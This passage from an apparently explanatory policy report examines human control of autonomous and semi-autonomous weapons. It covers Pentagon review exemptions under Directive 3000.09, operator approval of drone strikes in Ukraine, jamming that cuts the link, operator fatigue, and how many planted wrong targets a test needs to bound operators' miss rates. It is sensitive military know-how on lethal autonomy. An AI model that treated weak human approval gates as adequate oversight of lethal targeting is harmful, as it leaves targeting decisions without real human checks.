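| What they rely on | Plans at first, then test results, training and a legal review | The display, messages and their own knowledge of the mission |

Before a system is fielded, the senior officials must verify that tests or other demonstrations have shown that the interface, training and procedures allow appropriate human judgment. Evidence from supervision experiments would be most useful at this point.

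However, semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Neither do some operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment, such as those defending a crewed ship against a sudden or overwhelming attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. A CCA with a mode for selecting and attacking targets by itself would need the review unless one of the other exemptions applied.

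Exempting semi-autonomous weapons from the review required for autonomous ones makes sense only if operators actually select the targets. If the software proposes a target every minute and the operator accepts nearly all of them within a second, a weapon designed as semi-autonomous is close to autonomous in use. The officials who review autonomous weapons would not have had to examine it, though it would still have to go through testing and a legal review and meet the interface requirements. Testers would find the problem only if they measured how carefully operators checked the targets.

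Outsiders have little chance of finding out which weapons have gone through senior review. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss this after the 2023 revision of DoD Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### What operators approve in Ukraine and Europe

In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026), who make the software they discuss, describe how approval works in Ukraine. At a command centre, the software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue a mission, based on its location, payload and chances of survival. The operator studies what the drones have found, confirms the target and decides whether to attack. This resembles the division of work in OPS-USERS.

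Fink and Westlake say they develop such systems, and they ask readers to "picture" the scene rather than reporting it from a particular mission. They also report that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. That figure, even if accurate, does not show how many drones each operator supervised or how many proposed targets operators refused.

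Jamming can also prevent an operator from approving anything during the attack. Suppose an operator selects a lorry as a target and the drone then loses its link. Two minutes later it arrives to find two similar lorries. If the drone needs new approval, it has to abandon the attack. If it needs only the absence of a veto, it could attack when the time ran out, although the operator never had a chance to object. If the earlier selection counts as approval, the outcome depends on whether the drone can tell the lorries apart.

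Where jamming is common, the most important approval may therefore come before launch, when someone judges whether the intelligence is good enough. Fink and Westlake write that Ukrainian forces have developed practical thresholds for this, but that many apply only to a particular unit, system or type of mission. They want NATO to turn these into common standards. Their advice would also help companies that sell this kind of software, but the underlying point seems right, because an operator who carefully checks a drone's route can still send it to the wrong place if the original report was wrong.

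Research on Ukrainian operators suggests that approving attacks is a small part of the job. Swedish Defence University's *Human in the Loop* (2026), a notice for a November 2026 seminar, summarises twelve in-depth interviews that Olga Matveieva and Vasil Navumau conducted with drone operators serving in combat. Their work was mostly maintenance, repair and coordination, using a changing mix of military, commercial and donated equipment. When operators were exhausted, the whole system worked less well, and it recovered when they could rotate and rest.

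Twelve interviews cannot show how common this is, and the findings are more about keeping drones working than about supervising fleets. But they describe work that the simulator experiments left out, since utilization there counted only tasks on the screen. An operator in the field with the same on-screen workload as one who is busy 40% of the time in a simulator might also have spent the night before the mission repairing drones. The interviews also suggest that armies might improve supervision by giving operators more rest.

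European policies set general standards for human control. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles as calling for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Like the American standard, these phrases do not specify how many vehicles one person may supervise or how much time that person needs to check a target.

### Measurements that would test the claims

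Each of these claims about operators calls for a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence offered | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Workload is overwhelming operators (Cropsey) | A general statement | Busy time, response times and missed requests as the number of drones rises |
| The Orchestrator cuts workload (Strasiser) | Challenge results to follow | The same operators flying the same mission with and without the software, then with more vehicles |
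| The operator controls the decision to attack (Fink and Westlake) | A description and a count of missions | How many planted wrong targets operators reject, and how many correct ones they accept |

For CCAs, the pilots would also have to fly their own aircraft during the test. Otherwise the results would apply to the desk operator in the example above, who still had a third of the time free with eight drones. The Orchestrator's test should include vehicles that fail or lose contact, because such vehicles took up much of the operators' attention in OFFSET.

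The number of wrong targets rejected is the most direct test of an approval gate, but it takes a lot of data. If operators reject every wrong target in a test, statisticians can estimate how often they might still miss one:

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of wrong targets in the test

If operators rejected all 60 wrong targets in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 wrong targets, all rejected. Both limits are at 95% confidence and assume independent trials. Repeated trials with the same person are not fully independent, so a real test would need more trials, spread over many operators.

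If the software is right 99% of the time, a test needs about 6,000 proposals to include sixty wrong targets. At one proposal a minute, this takes 100 hours of simulated missions, or five hours each for twenty operators. Researchers can shorten the test by making the software wrong more often, as Mercado and colleagues did. But operators who keep seeing mistakes have a reason to stay careful, so a short test would probably make the approval gate look more reliable than it would be in service.
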